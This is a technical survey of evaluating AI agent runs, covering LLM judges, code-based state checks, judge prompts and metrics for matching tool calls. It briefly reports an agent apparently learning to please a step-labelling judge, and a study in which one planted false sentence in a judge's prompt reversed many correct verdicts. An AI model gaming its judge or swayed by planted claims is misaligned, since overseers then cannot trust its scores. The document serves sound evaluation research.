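Much of a computer's state never appears in screenshots, and no prompt can fix that. A document may look finished even though the agent never saved it. In a terminal, the judge sees only the last few lines and has to guess the rest. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an LLM judge with hand-written code on 120 runs, using the same checklist for both. The code, which read the exact state of the applications, agreed with people on 113 runs, while the judge agreed on 95. On individual checklist items, the judge matched people 92% of the time and the code 97%, but one wrong item can be enough to change the verdict on a whole task.

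### A record of what changed

For an agent that works through tools and a database, the evaluator can add a list of what the run changed. For the refund run it might look like this:

```
refunds:        added    order 4417, EUR 72.00
orders:         changed  4417, "delivered" -> "refunded"
customers:      no changes
subscriptions:  no changes
```

A program can produce this list by comparing copies of the database from before and after the run. This works even for tasks without a reference outcome. The judge then decides whether the listed changes are the ones the customer asked for and whether the policy allows them.

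The list would make a refund of EUR 80.00 easy to spot. It would also contradict the invented promise about a subscription, since the subscriptions have not changed. But when the full price was due, the list is the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility, so the judge still needs the trajectory to detect a skipped check.

*Agent World Model* (2026), which builds artificial environments for training agents, gives its judge both the agent's trajectory and the results of a database check. For each task, a language model reads the task, the database's structure and its initial contents, then writes code that inspects the database for signs of success or failure. After the run, the judge may classify the task as completed only if the trajectory indicates success and the database confirms it. A weakness of this method is that the model-written code may check the wrong part of the database.

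### Judges that inspect the environment

An evaluator who can't predict what evidence the judge will need can give it tools to find that evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues for this approach. If a verdict depends on the contents of a file that isn't in the prompt, more reasoning won't supply them, and a judge without tools has to guess.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the tools help. It used 155 tasks and 516 agent runs from three areas: web research, work with files and databases, and office software (slides, documents and spreadsheets). For the last two areas, it recreated the end state by repeating the agent's recorded actions in a separate copy of the environment. The judge could then open files, query the database or click through the document before giving its verdict. In the research tasks, the judge could visit web pages to check the agent's claims.

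They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning effort) | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points each to DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini. With tools, DeepSeek did better than the best judge without them, but GPT-5 mini still did worse than Gemini 3 Pro without them.

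About half the runs in the file, database and office tasks had succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have scored between 62 and 67. A score of 72 or 77 is modest by comparison. On file tasks and slides, the tools reduced wrong rejections much more than wrong acceptances. DeepSeek rejected 30% of the successful file runs without tools and only 9% with them, but it accepted about half of the failed runs either way. On slides, GPT-5 mini's wrong rejections fell from 67% to 29%, while its wrong acceptances stayed at around 15%. On spreadsheets, however, its wrong acceptances fell from 37% to 9%.

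A judge can find the evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Shi and colleagues sorted the DeepSeek judge's errors and found that, on the file tasks, few came from failing to use its tools. In most, the judge misread what the tools returned, or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. One task asked the agent to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each in the old folder. The judge compared all the files, found seven pairs with one copy still in place, and considered that the task might require moving both copies. It then decided the agent's interpretation was defensible and passed the run.

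Giving the judge more tool-use turns raised scores in every area Shi and colleagues tested, and most of the gain came when the original limit was low. More reasoning effort helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 72.4 to 76.0 at medium effort but fell to 73.8 at high effort.

The choice of what to inspect matters too. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge into two models. One lists the conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved, and the other operates the computer to settle the unresolved ones. When the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. A small model the team had trained for the job requested a search for a slide without notes and stopped once one was found.

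Judges that used a 4-billion-parameter model with no extra training and saw only screenshots agreed with the benchmarks' code on 63–65% of runs, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. With the VeriCUA design, the same model reached 70%. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 in that design gave 68%, while training it to choose checks gave 74%. Training therefore helped more than using a larger model, although the trained judge still disagreed with the code on about a quarter of runs.

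Inspecting the end state can also change it. If the judge opens a menu or closes a dialog, an unsaved edit may be lost, and rerunning the agent might not reproduce that state. VeriCUA therefore gets only one attempt at each end state during training, and AJ-Bench uses separate copies and leaves out office tasks whose end state isn't reproducible. At the refund desk, the judge should have tools that read orders and refunds but none that issue refunds, and it should query a copy saved when the run ended. Otherwise, a colleague who corrects the refund an hour later could make a failed run look successful.

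Giving a judge tools does not protect it from misleading remarks in its prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges access to the finished environment and added one false sentence to the prompt, for example that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet. This reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the run because it deferred to the supposed expert. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge likewise found the right answer and then abandoned it.

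Real prompts often contain such remarks, for example a label from a cheaper first screening or a note from a reviewer. Leaving them out is safest. If the evaluator wants the judge to look into a suspicion, it is better to ask the judge to check it than to state that it is true. In a related test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the types of error in failed runs, asking it to check for an error swayed it far less than asserting that the error was there.

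### Runs that are too long

A refund takes half a dozen steps, but an agent that operates a computer may take more than a hundred, each with a screenshot. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to judge runs of this length step by step instead of giving a single verdict at the end. They divided each of 305 tasks into subgoals, nine on average, and wanted to know for every step which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

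One team first asked the judge about every combination of step and subgoal in a separate request. An average run of 55 steps needed about 500 requests, and the judge couldn't see what had happened before the step it was judging. The team then switched to one request per step and included a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had worked on. This reduced the number of requests, but they had to run one after another, which was slow. In the final design, the judge receives the whole run in a single request, with the agent's reasoning, action and screenshot for each step, followed by the list of subgoals. The team also marks each action on its screenshot, because a command to click at position (125, 61) is hard to interpret otherwise.

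A single request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, the number of images or text length.

| Judge | Right about whether a subgoal was completed | Cost for all 305 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent human reviewer | 95.6% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 94.1% | $250 |
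| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 91.2% | $15 |

The best model was right about 94% of the subgoals, which is close to a person's accuracy. A judge that always answered yes would have been right about 65% of the time, because the agents completed about that share of the subgoals. The model was much weaker at recognising that a subgoal was impossible in the given environment. On that task it scored 62, averaging the F1 for "yes" and for "no", while the human reviewer scored 92. More reasoning didn't help there, and the judge tended to treat subgoals as feasible by default.

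When a run is too long for the judge model, evaluators have to shorten it. The judge in *OpenComputer* first reads the agent's reasoning and actions, then selects the few steps likely to contain evidence for each condition and inspects only those. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses a program to fit a run into a fixed number of characters. The program keeps every step's input, type and status in their original order and cuts only the outputs, which account for most of the length. It removes repeated outputs, then selects passages that relate to the task and don't duplicate earlier selections.

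Shortening the record of a run can make a judge miss many verdicts it would otherwise get right. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, showed seven models the same runs in full and in reduced form, and counted how many verdicts that were correct on the full record became wrong or missing on the reduced one.

| What the judge saw instead of the full record | Correct verdicts lost |
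|---|---|
| Several operations merged into one | 31.0% |
| Only the result of work that the agent delegated to another agent | 30.9% |
| A marker in place of earlier steps, with recent steps intact | 20.3% |

These figures average over four kinds of judge prompt. Judges that gave their verdict directly lost fewer, between 14% and 17%, but nearly all their losses were wrong verdicts. Judges that first had to name their evidence lost more, mostly because they declined to give a verdict. For many purposes, declining is better than giving a wrong verdict, because a person can review an undecided run, while a wrong verdict goes straight into the score.

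When Sheshanarayana and Goli put the missing material back, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. The researchers also ran a smaller test with two models, in which they put back only the names of the actions and tools, without parameters, returned values or text.

| What the judge got on the second attempt | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same reduced record | 23–33% |
| The names of the missing actions and tools | 34–54% |
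| The complete missing material | 74–83% |

Asking again with the same record recovered up to a third of the original loss, so some of that loss was evidently chance. Still, a list of calls without their contents is a poor substitute for the record. If a run has to be shortened, the parameters and returned values that bear on a condition should be cut last. The study probably overstates the harm of a careful summary, because it replaced earlier steps with a bare marker instead of a description of what happened. It also included verdicts on safety and on which of two runs was better, so the losses for completion alone may differ.

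## Writing the judge prompt and its criteria

Once the evaluator has chosen the evidence, the prompt must specify what the judge should look for and how it should answer. Published prompts differ widely on both. The prompt from *CoEvolve*, the Alibaba training method that invents practice tasks for agents, is a useful example to examine because its five criteria cover most of the ways a run can go wrong and its gaps are easy to see.

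### A prompt with five criteria

In this method, a language model explores an environment, and another prompt turns the recorded actions into tasks, each with a sequence of actions that should solve it. An agent then receives the task and that solution and tries to complete the task. The judge reads about the attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded.

One invented task uses BFCL's simulated file system. The agent has to create a non-empty file named `test.txt`, copy it to `test_copy.txt`, and verify that both files have the same content. The solution has five calls:

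```
touch(file_name='test.txt')
echo(content='...', file_name='test.txt')
cp(source='test.txt', destination='test_copy.txt')
cat(file_name='test.txt')
cat(file_name='test_copy.txt')
```

Here `touch` creates an empty file, `echo` writes text into it, `cp` copies it and `cat` displays what a file contains.

The judge's prompt has six fields for a program to fill in.

| Field | Contents | Use to the judge |
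|---|---|---|
| Task description | What the agent should achieve | Sets the goal |
| Query | The request in short form | Gives details such as the file names |
| Expected outcome | An API call or a result | Serves as the reference |
| Action modality | A hint about the form of the agent's actions | Helps the judge read them, for example as Python code |
| Trajectory summary | A shortened account of the run | Main evidence about the steps |
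| Final observation | What the environment returned last | Evidence about the outcome |

If the expected outcome in the judge prompt lists specific tool calls, the judge may reject an agent that reached the same result in another way. If it gives only the result, the judge has to work out the right parameters from the query.

The prompt then lists five aspects to consider. The last column gives a fault in the file task that each one would catch.

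| Criterion | Question for the judge | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| API matching | Did the agent call the required functions? | It never displays the files, so it has verified nothing |
| Parameter usage | Were the parameters correct and sufficient? | It copies the file to `copy.txt` |
| Logical flow | Was the order of the steps logical, without unreasonable gaps? | It copies the file before writing the text, so the copy is empty |
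| Final result | Did the agent reach the expected outcome and obtain the necessary information? | It deletes the original after copying it |
| Failed or skipped steps | Did an error, an omission or invalid code prevent the task from running? | `cp` returns an error and the agent carries on |

The criteria overlap a lot. Copying to the wrong file name is a parameter error, but it also makes the final result wrong. If the agent then tries to display `test_copy.txt`, the resulting error counts as a failed step. The overlap does little harm when the judge gives a single true-or-false verdict, because one serious fault is enough for a rejection. If an evaluator turned the five criteria into a score out of five, one wrong file name could lower the score by three points.

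None of the five is quite redundant, though. The final state doesn't show whether the agent verified the files, because displaying a file doesn't change that state. A list of correct calls with correct parameters doesn't show that the calls worked.

### When good intent is not enough

The prompt doesn't specify how to combine the criteria, except in a note at the end. There the judge learns that a run is not a success if the agent never called the correct API, used incorrect parameters or missed the result, "even if the intent seemed right". (The same note tells the judge to ignore connection timeouts and invalid actions.)

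A rule like this is useful because judges can be lenient. In Shi and colleagues' tests, one judge excused leftover duplicate files. In the file task, an agent might correctly say that it will now make the copy but then get the file name wrong, so the file the user asked for doesn't exist.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), which uses a model to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs, has a judge prompt with almost the opposite standard. The judge receives only the final answer and must count a request as solved if the answer makes a genuine attempt at every part, even if the information is wrong, unless there is a severe factual error. A support agent that claims to have refunded a customer would therefore pass whether or not it issued the refund. The prompt measures whether the agent responded to the whole request, which is a much weaker condition than completing it.

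Taken literally, however, the strict rule in *CoEvolve* rejects some good runs. For example, an agent that passes a wrong file name, reads the error message and corrects itself has still used incorrect parameters. The phrase "correct API" also implies that there is only one. And the closing note doesn't mention logical flow or skipped steps, so the judge has to decide whether to pass an agent that omits `touch` because `echo` creates the file anyway.

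*CuES* (2025), an earlier task-generation method that inspired parts of *CoEvolve*'s code, is more explicit about such departures. Its judge checks that the agent reached the goal and followed the suggested path, but allows small detours that the environment requires, such as granting a permission. With the default settings, 62% of the generated tasks passed in AppWorld and only 17% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Pass rates like these don't show whether the rejected tasks were bad or the judge was too strict about the path.

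A strict judge does little harm when it screens practice tasks. The agent already has the solution, so a departure from it suggests that something is wrong, and a mistaken rejection loses only one invented task. *CoEvolve* keeps even a rejected task if the environment returned a positive reward. In a benchmark, the agent has to find its own solution, and every mistaken rejection lowers its score. An evaluator who uses the prompt in a benchmark should add an instruction to accept other functions and steps that lead to the same outcome.

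### Parameters that the summary leaves out

The parameter criterion has a more basic problem, which is that the judge receives a summary of the run. Two summaries of the same faulty attempt might read:

```
The agent created a file with some text, copied it
and displayed the contents.
```

```
1. touch(file_name='test.txt') -> ok
2. echo(content='hello', file_name='test.txt') -> ok
3. cp(source='test.txt', destination='copy.txt') -> ok
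4. cat(file_name='test.txt') -> hello
5. cat(file_name='copy.txt') -> hello
```

Only the longer version lets the judge notice the wrong name. With the shorter one, the judge cannot check the parameters and may instead take them from the expected outcome, which contains the correct name, and so compare the reference with itself.

The *CoEvolve* paper lists a prompt for each of its main uses of a language model, but none for writing this summary. It does include a prompt for a different summary, which guides further exploration after a weak run. That summary has to recap the task, the key actions and the outcome, with no mention of parameters. The front page of the *CoEvolve* code repository names the two earlier systems the software builds on, AgentEvolver and veRL, but doesn't describe how the software produces the judge's summary. A program may simply list the calls and their results, in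 which case the judge has what it needs.

The final observation doesn't reliably make up for a poor summary. It helps in the file task, where it shows the contents of the copy. Another invented task, for AppWorld, asks the agent to like every song in a Spotify queue that the user hasn't already liked. The last call in its solution marks the task as finished, and the response to that call is unlikely to show which songs the agent liked, so that information must come from earlier steps.

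An evaluator who writes a similar prompt can avoid the problem by having code copy the calls into it, with their parameters unchanged.

### What validation was worth

In one *CoEvolve* experiment, the researchers switched off validation and added every invented task to the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and measured the percentage of test tasks it completed.

| Training tasks | BFCL | AppWorld |
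|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of invented tasks | 58.00 | 28.57 |
| New tasks added during training, without validation | 58.50 | 27.38 |
| New tasks added during training, with validation | 63.00 | 35.71 |

Without validation, the score fell from 63.00 to 58.50 on BFCL and from 35.71 to 27.38 on AppWorld. The AppWorld test set has 168 tasks, so the agent completed 46 of them instead of 60. Adding unvalidated tasks was hardly better than adding none (top row), although 70–85% of the new tasks passed validation at various points in training. A minority of bad tasks seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the good ones.

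This gain can't all be credited to the judge's prompt, because validation also ran each task in the environment, which alone exposes solutions that call a missing function or refer to a file that doesn't exist. Discarding every task whose solution produced an error might have achieved much of the gain without a judge. To measure the prompt's contribution, the researchers would have had to keep the execution step and change only the prompt. The paper also gives a single figure for each setting, with no indication of how much the results vary between training runs.

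### With or without a reference

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the system on which the *CoEvolve* code builds, compares judges more directly. It too had a model explore an environment and invent tasks from what it found. Because the exploration comes first, its record already contains a way to solve each task. A language model extracts the essential steps from a condensed version of this record to form a reference solution. The system then runs the solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails, since the model may have made up a step.

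During training, the agent attempts the tasks without being given the solution, and a judge (Qwen3-235B-A22B) compares its trajectory with the reference. The trajectory must include every essential step or an equivalent that does the same job. Accepting equivalents removes the difficulty with "the correct API", but the judge now has to decide what counts as equivalent.

Zhai and colleagues trained agents on the same kind of invented tasks with three versions of the judge. With the most basic judge, the agent barely improved. Adding scoring rules helped significantly, and adding the reference solution brought a further substantial gain. They describe the result as close to training on tasks written by people. Their main results support this on AppWorld, where a 14-billion-parameter agent reached 44.3% with invented tasks and 46.1% with human-written ones, but the gap was wider on BFCL, at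 60.3% and 68.6%.

This is better evidence about prompts than the *CoEvolve* experiment because it changed the judge. But it measures how well the agents learned, not how often the verdicts were right. The scoring rules also replaced a plain verdict with a finer score, which may help training even if the judge is no more accurate.

A reference solution can also mislead a judge. Running the solution shows that its calls work, but not that it does what the task asks. If the task is to like only new songs and the reference likes all of them, a judge that trusts the reference will reject an agent that correctly likes only the new ones.

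Some judges have no reference solution or database to inspect. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) produced training runs in which a language model simulated the tools' responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each finished run three times, and the researchers kept the run if at least two verdicts were positive.

To check the judge, human annotators assessed 100 runs it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. They disagreed with 8 of the acceptances and 2 of the rejections, so overall agreement was 95%. If the sample is typical, roughly 1,000 of the 13,506 runs in the final training set are faulty. The annotators used the same criteria as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the criteria well, but it can't show whether the criteria were right.

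A reference is less necessary when the request and the tool responses determine the right outcome. In one simulated run, the user wants to remove everything over $20 from a food delivery cart. The cart contains a steak at $28.99, a salmon at $24.50 and three cheaper items. The agent removes the steak and the salmon, then displays the cart again. A judge with the full record can work out what should have happened and see that it did. Judging is harder when the right answer depends on something no tool returned, such as a page the agent never opened.

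The failures in this study also suggest which errors a judge prompt could name. The judge rejected 32% of finished runs when agents had to make one call at a time, compared with 22% when they wrote a program. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that dropped one of the user's conditions, combined intermediate figures wrongly, relied on outdated values or took shortcuts in a long series of repeated steps. A criterion such as "logical flow" doesn't direct a judge to any of these errors specifically.

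### Yes or no, or a score

A true-or-false verdict gives the same result for a run that did nine tenths of the work as for one that did nothing. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) used a three-point scale instead. It tested language models that control a robot arm, on 54 tasks such as putting a lemon and a peach in the trash. A judge received the task, a correct sequence of actions and the agent's sequence. The judge gave 2 points if the agent had completed every subtask with the right parameter values, 1 if it had completed at least one subtask, and 0 otherwise.

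The study used a judge because the objects can go into the basket in any order, so a strict comparison of sequences would reject good solutions. The judge's reading of the parameters mattered a great deal because the main experiments, to save time, used a simplified simulator that accepted any movement in the right format. The simulator could not show that the arm had put a lemon in the wrong place.

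The published success rates correspond to half credit for a score of 1:

$\text{success rate} = \frac{2n_2 + n_1}{2N}$

where $n_2$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of runs with 2 points and 1 point, and $N$ is the number of tasks.

| Agent | Fully solved | Partly solved | Not solved | Published success rate | Share fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, with tool calls | 47 | 7 | 0 | 93.5% | 87.0% |
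| Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing code | 25 | 29 | 0 | 73.1% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with tool calls | 9 | 40 | 5 | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, writing code | 0 | 23 | 31 | 21.3% | 0% |

Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues score tasks on a three-point scale and call the average a success rate, so DeepSeek-R1-7B has a success rate of 21.3% without having completed a single task. The scores are informative, and the researchers publish the counts, but calling the average a success rate can mislead readers. An evaluator who wants to give partial credit should report it separately from the share of completed tasks.

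The way they combined the judges' scores causes a smaller problem. Three models scored each run, and the majority score counted. If all three gave different scores, the result was their average, 1. A run on which the judges disagreed completely therefore gets the same score as one they all considered partly solved.

Zhai and colleagues use a continuous score, with a high range for correct solutions and a low range for incorrect ones. Within each range, the score depends on things like efficiency and errors along the way. A cut-off between the ranges would give a yes-or-no verdict, except that the judge also gives zero to any run with irrelevant, invented or repeated steps that have no clear justification. An agent that paid the right refund after looking up the order twice could get zero. That may be sensible in training, where the aim is to discourage waste, but it means the score doesn't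 measure completion.

A judge can also assess individual steps. In a separate part of *AgentEvolver*, a judge reads the whole run and its final score, then labels each step good or bad by whether it contributed to the result. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter agent reached 57.4% when Zhai and colleagues trained it on final scores alone, 53.0% with step labels alone and 62.0% with both. Giving the step labels three times the weight sped up early learning on AppWorld but lowered the final result from about 59% to 43%, possibly because the agent learned to please the judge. Step labels usefully supplement a verdict on the outcome, but an agent can take many good steps and still fail the task.

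### One verdict or one per criterion

*CoEvolve* gives its judge five criteria but has it return a single verdict. When the verdict is "false", the judge's reason may name the criterion that failed, but a program can't easily count such reasons. Nobody can tell from a "true" verdict whether the judge applied all five criteria.

Alternatively, the judge can give a separate finding for each criterion, and code can combine them. Cao and colleagues did this with their six checks on customer service runs. Separate findings make omissions visible, and an evaluator who later decides that one criterion doesn't matter can recalculate the scores without rerunning the judge.

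The drawback is that each additional criterion is another chance to reject a good run. Suppose a judge correctly passes a sound run on each criterion with probability $q$, and that its errors are independent. With $k$ criteria, the sound run passes them all with probability

$P = q^k$

If $q$ is 97%, a judge with five criteria rejects 14% of sound runs, and one with ten rejects 26%. In practice the errors will often coincide, so fewer sound runs will be rejected, but the calculation is a reason to keep the list short and remove overlapping criteria.

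Where criteria have to overlap, the prompt can include rules for telling them apart. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, uses a prompt that lists 11 types of failure and tells the judge to assign each failed run the most specific type that applies. For example, an agent that reads the wrong row of a table has misread the output, while one that reads everything correctly but adds up the figures wrongly has made an error in combining the results. The judge must also cite the turn or sentence where the failure occurred.

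Another line in that prompt should not go into a completion judge's prompt. It states that the run scored below full marks and requires the judge to select a type of failure. This is reasonable in the original prompt because a scorer has already found a fault. A completion judge has to decide whether there is a fault at all, and the line could lead it to invent one.

### Reasons before verdicts

*CoEvolve* asks the judge for its verdict first and its reason second. A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason that comes after the verdict cannot change it. For example, the judge may pass a run and only then, in its explanation, mention that a file has the wrong name. Models that think before they answer are less exposed to this problem, but many cheap judges don't think first.

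*VoiceAgentBench* (2025), which tests voice assistants, has GPT-4o mini compare the parameters in a call with the expected ones and reason step by step before it answers correct or incorrect. In one example, a user planning a trip to Mumbai asks for nearby supermarkets, and the assistant enters "Maharashtra", the state, as the city. Writing out what the user wanted and what the call contained makes such an error hard to overlook. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), the judge also writes its reasoning, between tags, before it answers yes or no.

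Changing the order takes no extra work if the prompt already asks for a reason, but it doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Mohammadi's judge several times mentioned an invented promise in its explanation and then accepted the run. Asking for the specific evidence behind each finding, rather than general reasoning, makes this less likely and gives a reviewer something to check.

### An improved prompt

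The prompt below turns the five criteria into conditions for the particular task. It is a starting point, and an evaluator should try it on runs with known outcomes before relying on it.

```
Decide whether an agent met each condition listed below.
Use only the evidence in this prompt.

REQUEST
{the user's exact words}

POLICY
{the rules the agent had to follow}

CONDITIONS
{a numbered list}

ONE POSSIBLE SOLUTION
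{reference calls and their result}
The agent may have worked differently. Accept any other route
that meets the conditions.

TOOL CALLS
{every call in order: number, function, all parameters,
returned value}

CHANGES TO THE ENVIRONMENT
{everything the run added, changed or deleted}

FINAL REPLY
{the agent's last message}

How to judge:
- Look for the call and its result to confirm that something
  happened. The agent's plans and claims are not proof.
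- Compare each name, number and date in a condition with the
  value the agent actually used.
- Disregard mistakes the agent corrected, unless an effect
  remains.
- Disregard unnecessary lookups, but not unnecessary changes.
- If the evidence does not show whether a condition was met,
  answer "unclear".

For each condition, write its number and then:
EVIDENCE: the call, change or sentence that settles it
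REASON: one or two sentences
FINDING: met, not met or unclear
```

For the file task, the conditions might be:

```
1. test.txt exists and contains text.
2. test_copy.txt is a copy of test.txt with the same text.
3. After making the copy, the agent compared the contents
   of the two files.
4. The agent changed no other files.
```

An agent that copied the file to `copy.txt` fails condition 2, and the judge has to cite the call with the wrong name. An agent that mistyped the name but then removed the stray file and tried again can pass. The evaluator can leave out any condition that code has already checked, which shortens the prompt and removes a chance of error.

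The prompt asks the judge for a finding on each condition, not for an overall verdict. A program then records a failure if any condition is "not met" and a success if all of them are "met", and sends the remaining runs to a person.

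## Checking API calls and parameters against the expected ones

Code is well suited to checking conditions about API calls because a tool call is structured data, with a function name and named parameters. A program can compare each call with the expected one, which leaves fewer conditions for the LLM judge to check. The evaluator still has to decide how closely a run must follow the reference and when two parameter values count as the same. A run can also make every expected call and still fail the task.

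### Ways to match the calls

Suppose the reference for a task consists of calls A, B and C, in that order.

| Method | What the run must contain | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sequence | Exactly these calls in this order | A B C | A B B C |
| Same order, extra calls allowed | These calls in this order, with anything in between | A X B C | B A C |
| Any order, no extra calls | Exactly these calls in any order | C A B | A B X C |
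| Superset | At least these calls, in any order | C X A B | A B |
| Subset | No calls other than these | A B | A B X |

Requiring an identical sequence of calls suits a fixed procedure, or a test that should reveal any change in an agent's behaviour. It is too strict for most judgements about completion, because a single repeated lookup makes the run fail. Superset matching solves that problem by allowing extra calls, but some of those calls may be harmful. An agent that makes all three expected calls and then cancels somebody else's order still passes. Subset matching rejects unexpected calls but allows expected ones to be missing, so an agent that does nothing passes.

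The names of these methods aren't standard. LangChain's *AgentEvals*, a library for testing agents, has strict, unordered, subset and superset modes, and its unordered mode allows no extra calls. *Evaluation Criteria*, from the documentation for Google's agent-building toolkit ADK, uses "any order" for a match that allows extra calls, as does Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*. In LangChain's terms, that is a superset match. Two teams that both report an any-order score may therefore have measured different things.

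LangChain has no mode that allows extra calls as long as the expected ones appear in order, but ADK and Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* do. The *Trajectory Evaluator* gives an LLM judge the user's rubric and three small matching programs (exact, in order, any order) to use as tools, and the judge chooses a score between 0 and 1. One example rubric assigns 1 for the right sequence, 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order, and 0 for wrong tools or missing steps. Code could apply this rubric without a judge.

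If a task has several good solutions, the reference can list them all. In *AuditKIT*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation library that compares each run with the listed solution that fits it best. They warn that the resulting score is optimistic, because the program chooses the solution after seeing the run. The list can also become long, since a task with three independent choices between two tools already has eight solutions. It is then easier to write conditions on the result than to list every solution.

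### Precision and recall over calls

The methods above return yes or no. To measure how close a run came to the reference, a program can pair the run's calls with the expected ones and count the pairs:

$\text{call precision} = \dfrac{|M|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{call recall} = \dfrac{|M|}{|R|}$

Here $P$ is the collection of calls the agent made, $R$ the collection of expected calls, and $M$ the set of matched pairs. Low call precision means the agent made unexpected calls, and low call recall means it left out expected ones. Both describe a single run, unlike a judge's precision and recall.

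Each call may belong to only one pair. Otherwise, if an agent paid the same refund twice, both payments could be matched to the one expected refund, and the duplicate would go unnoticed.

The way a program forms the pairs can change the score. Suppose a call matches if it has at least the expected parameters, and the reference contains these two searches:

```
R1: find_orders(email="lena@example.com")
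R2: find_orders(email="lena@example.com", year=2026)
```

The agent makes both calls, but makes the one with the year first. That call fits both R1 and R2. A program that pairs each call with the first expected call it fits will pair this one with R1. The agent's second call has no year, so it can't match R2, and call recall is 50% even though the agent did everything expected. Arora and colleagues avoid this by searching for the largest possible set of pairs. They read the code of existing tools and found that BFCL, AgentEvals and another library, DeepEval, all use the simpler first-fit method.

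These formulas ignore order. To account for it, a program can count only the longest series of expected calls that the agent made in the right order. In an example from the documentation for Pydantic's evaluation library, the reference is a, b, c and the agent calls a, x, b. The longest series is a, b, so precision and recall are both two thirds.

The score over many runs also depends on how the runs are averaged. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that also handle images, adds up the matched calls in all runs before dividing, so longer runs count for more. If an agent makes 10 of 20 expected calls in one run and 2 of 2 in another, this method gives a recall of 55%, while averaging the two runs' recalls gives 75%.

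An average score over calls doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. Arora and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 100 BFCL questions that each need several independent calls. The model's average F1 over calls was 90%, but it made the full set of correct calls on only 81 questions. If a task needs all of its calls, the relevant figure is 81%.

The list of expected calls can also be empty, when no tool fits the request or the agent should refuse it. The formulas then divide by zero, so the program needs a separate rule. Pydantic's rule gives full marks if the expected and actual lists are both empty, and zero if only one is. On 100 BFCL questions that no tool could answer, Qwen2.5-14B correctly made no call 71 times.

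### When two values count as the same

Before comparing a parameter with the expected value, code can check it against the tool's specification. In Lee and colleagues' simulated environments, a program checked for missing parameters and wrong types, and returned an error without calling the model that simulated the tools. A specification can also restrict a parameter's values, for example to positive amounts or to either "sent" or "received".

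A call can match the API specification and still be wrong. For example, a refund of EUR 100 has the right type and format even if only EUR 90 is due. On the BFCL questions with several calls, about 99% of Qwen2.5-14B's calls were valid according to the specifications, but the model got a fifth of the questions wrong. The evaluation also has to compare each value with the expected one, and the right comparison depends on the parameter.

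| Parameter | Expected | Agent's value | What recognises them as the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | "5120" | "5120" | Exact comparison |
| `amount_eur` | 90.00 | "90" | Comparison as numbers |
| `pickup_date` | 2026-12-07 | "7 December 2026" | Comparison as dates |
| `city` | "San Francisco" | "SF" | A list of accepted names, or a language model |
| `reason` | "Outside the 30-day return window" | "Bought 45 days ago, returns close after 30" | A language model |

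Exact string equality is the right check for identifiers such as order numbers. A numeric comparison would treat "0417" and "417" as equal, but they could be two different orders.

*Normalised equality* means that a program converts both values to a common form before comparing them. For example, it converts amounts to decimal numbers and dates to a standard format. An example in LangChain's documentation converts city names to lower case, only for the weather tool, so that "san francisco" matches "San Francisco". A date such as 05/06/2026 is ambiguous because it could mean 5 June or 6 May. The program should use the format in the tool's specification, because that is how the tool will read the date.

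Numbers in running text are even harder to check. In one of Arora and colleagues' tests, two older models answered questions about a company's annual report, and a simple program compared the first number in each answer with the first number in the reference. It treated "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million" as different. The program marked 38% and 41% of the models' answers correct, while an LLM judge accepted 83% and 87% of the same answers. Nobody compared the judge with human labels, so it may have been too lenient, but the program clearly rejected some good answers. Converting the units wouldn't have been enough, because the first figure is rounded and the two would still differ by 4 million. The program would also have to allow small differences, which is fine for reporting revenue, but a refund should be correct to the cent.

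Checking whether a parameter's value means the same as the expected one requires a language model when there are too many acceptable wordings to list, as with the reason an agent gives for passing a case to a colleague. If there are only a few, code can check them. BFCL, for example, lists the accepted values for each parameter. LangChain shows an LLM judge accepting "SF" where the reference has "San Francisco", but a short list of alternative names could also have handled this case.

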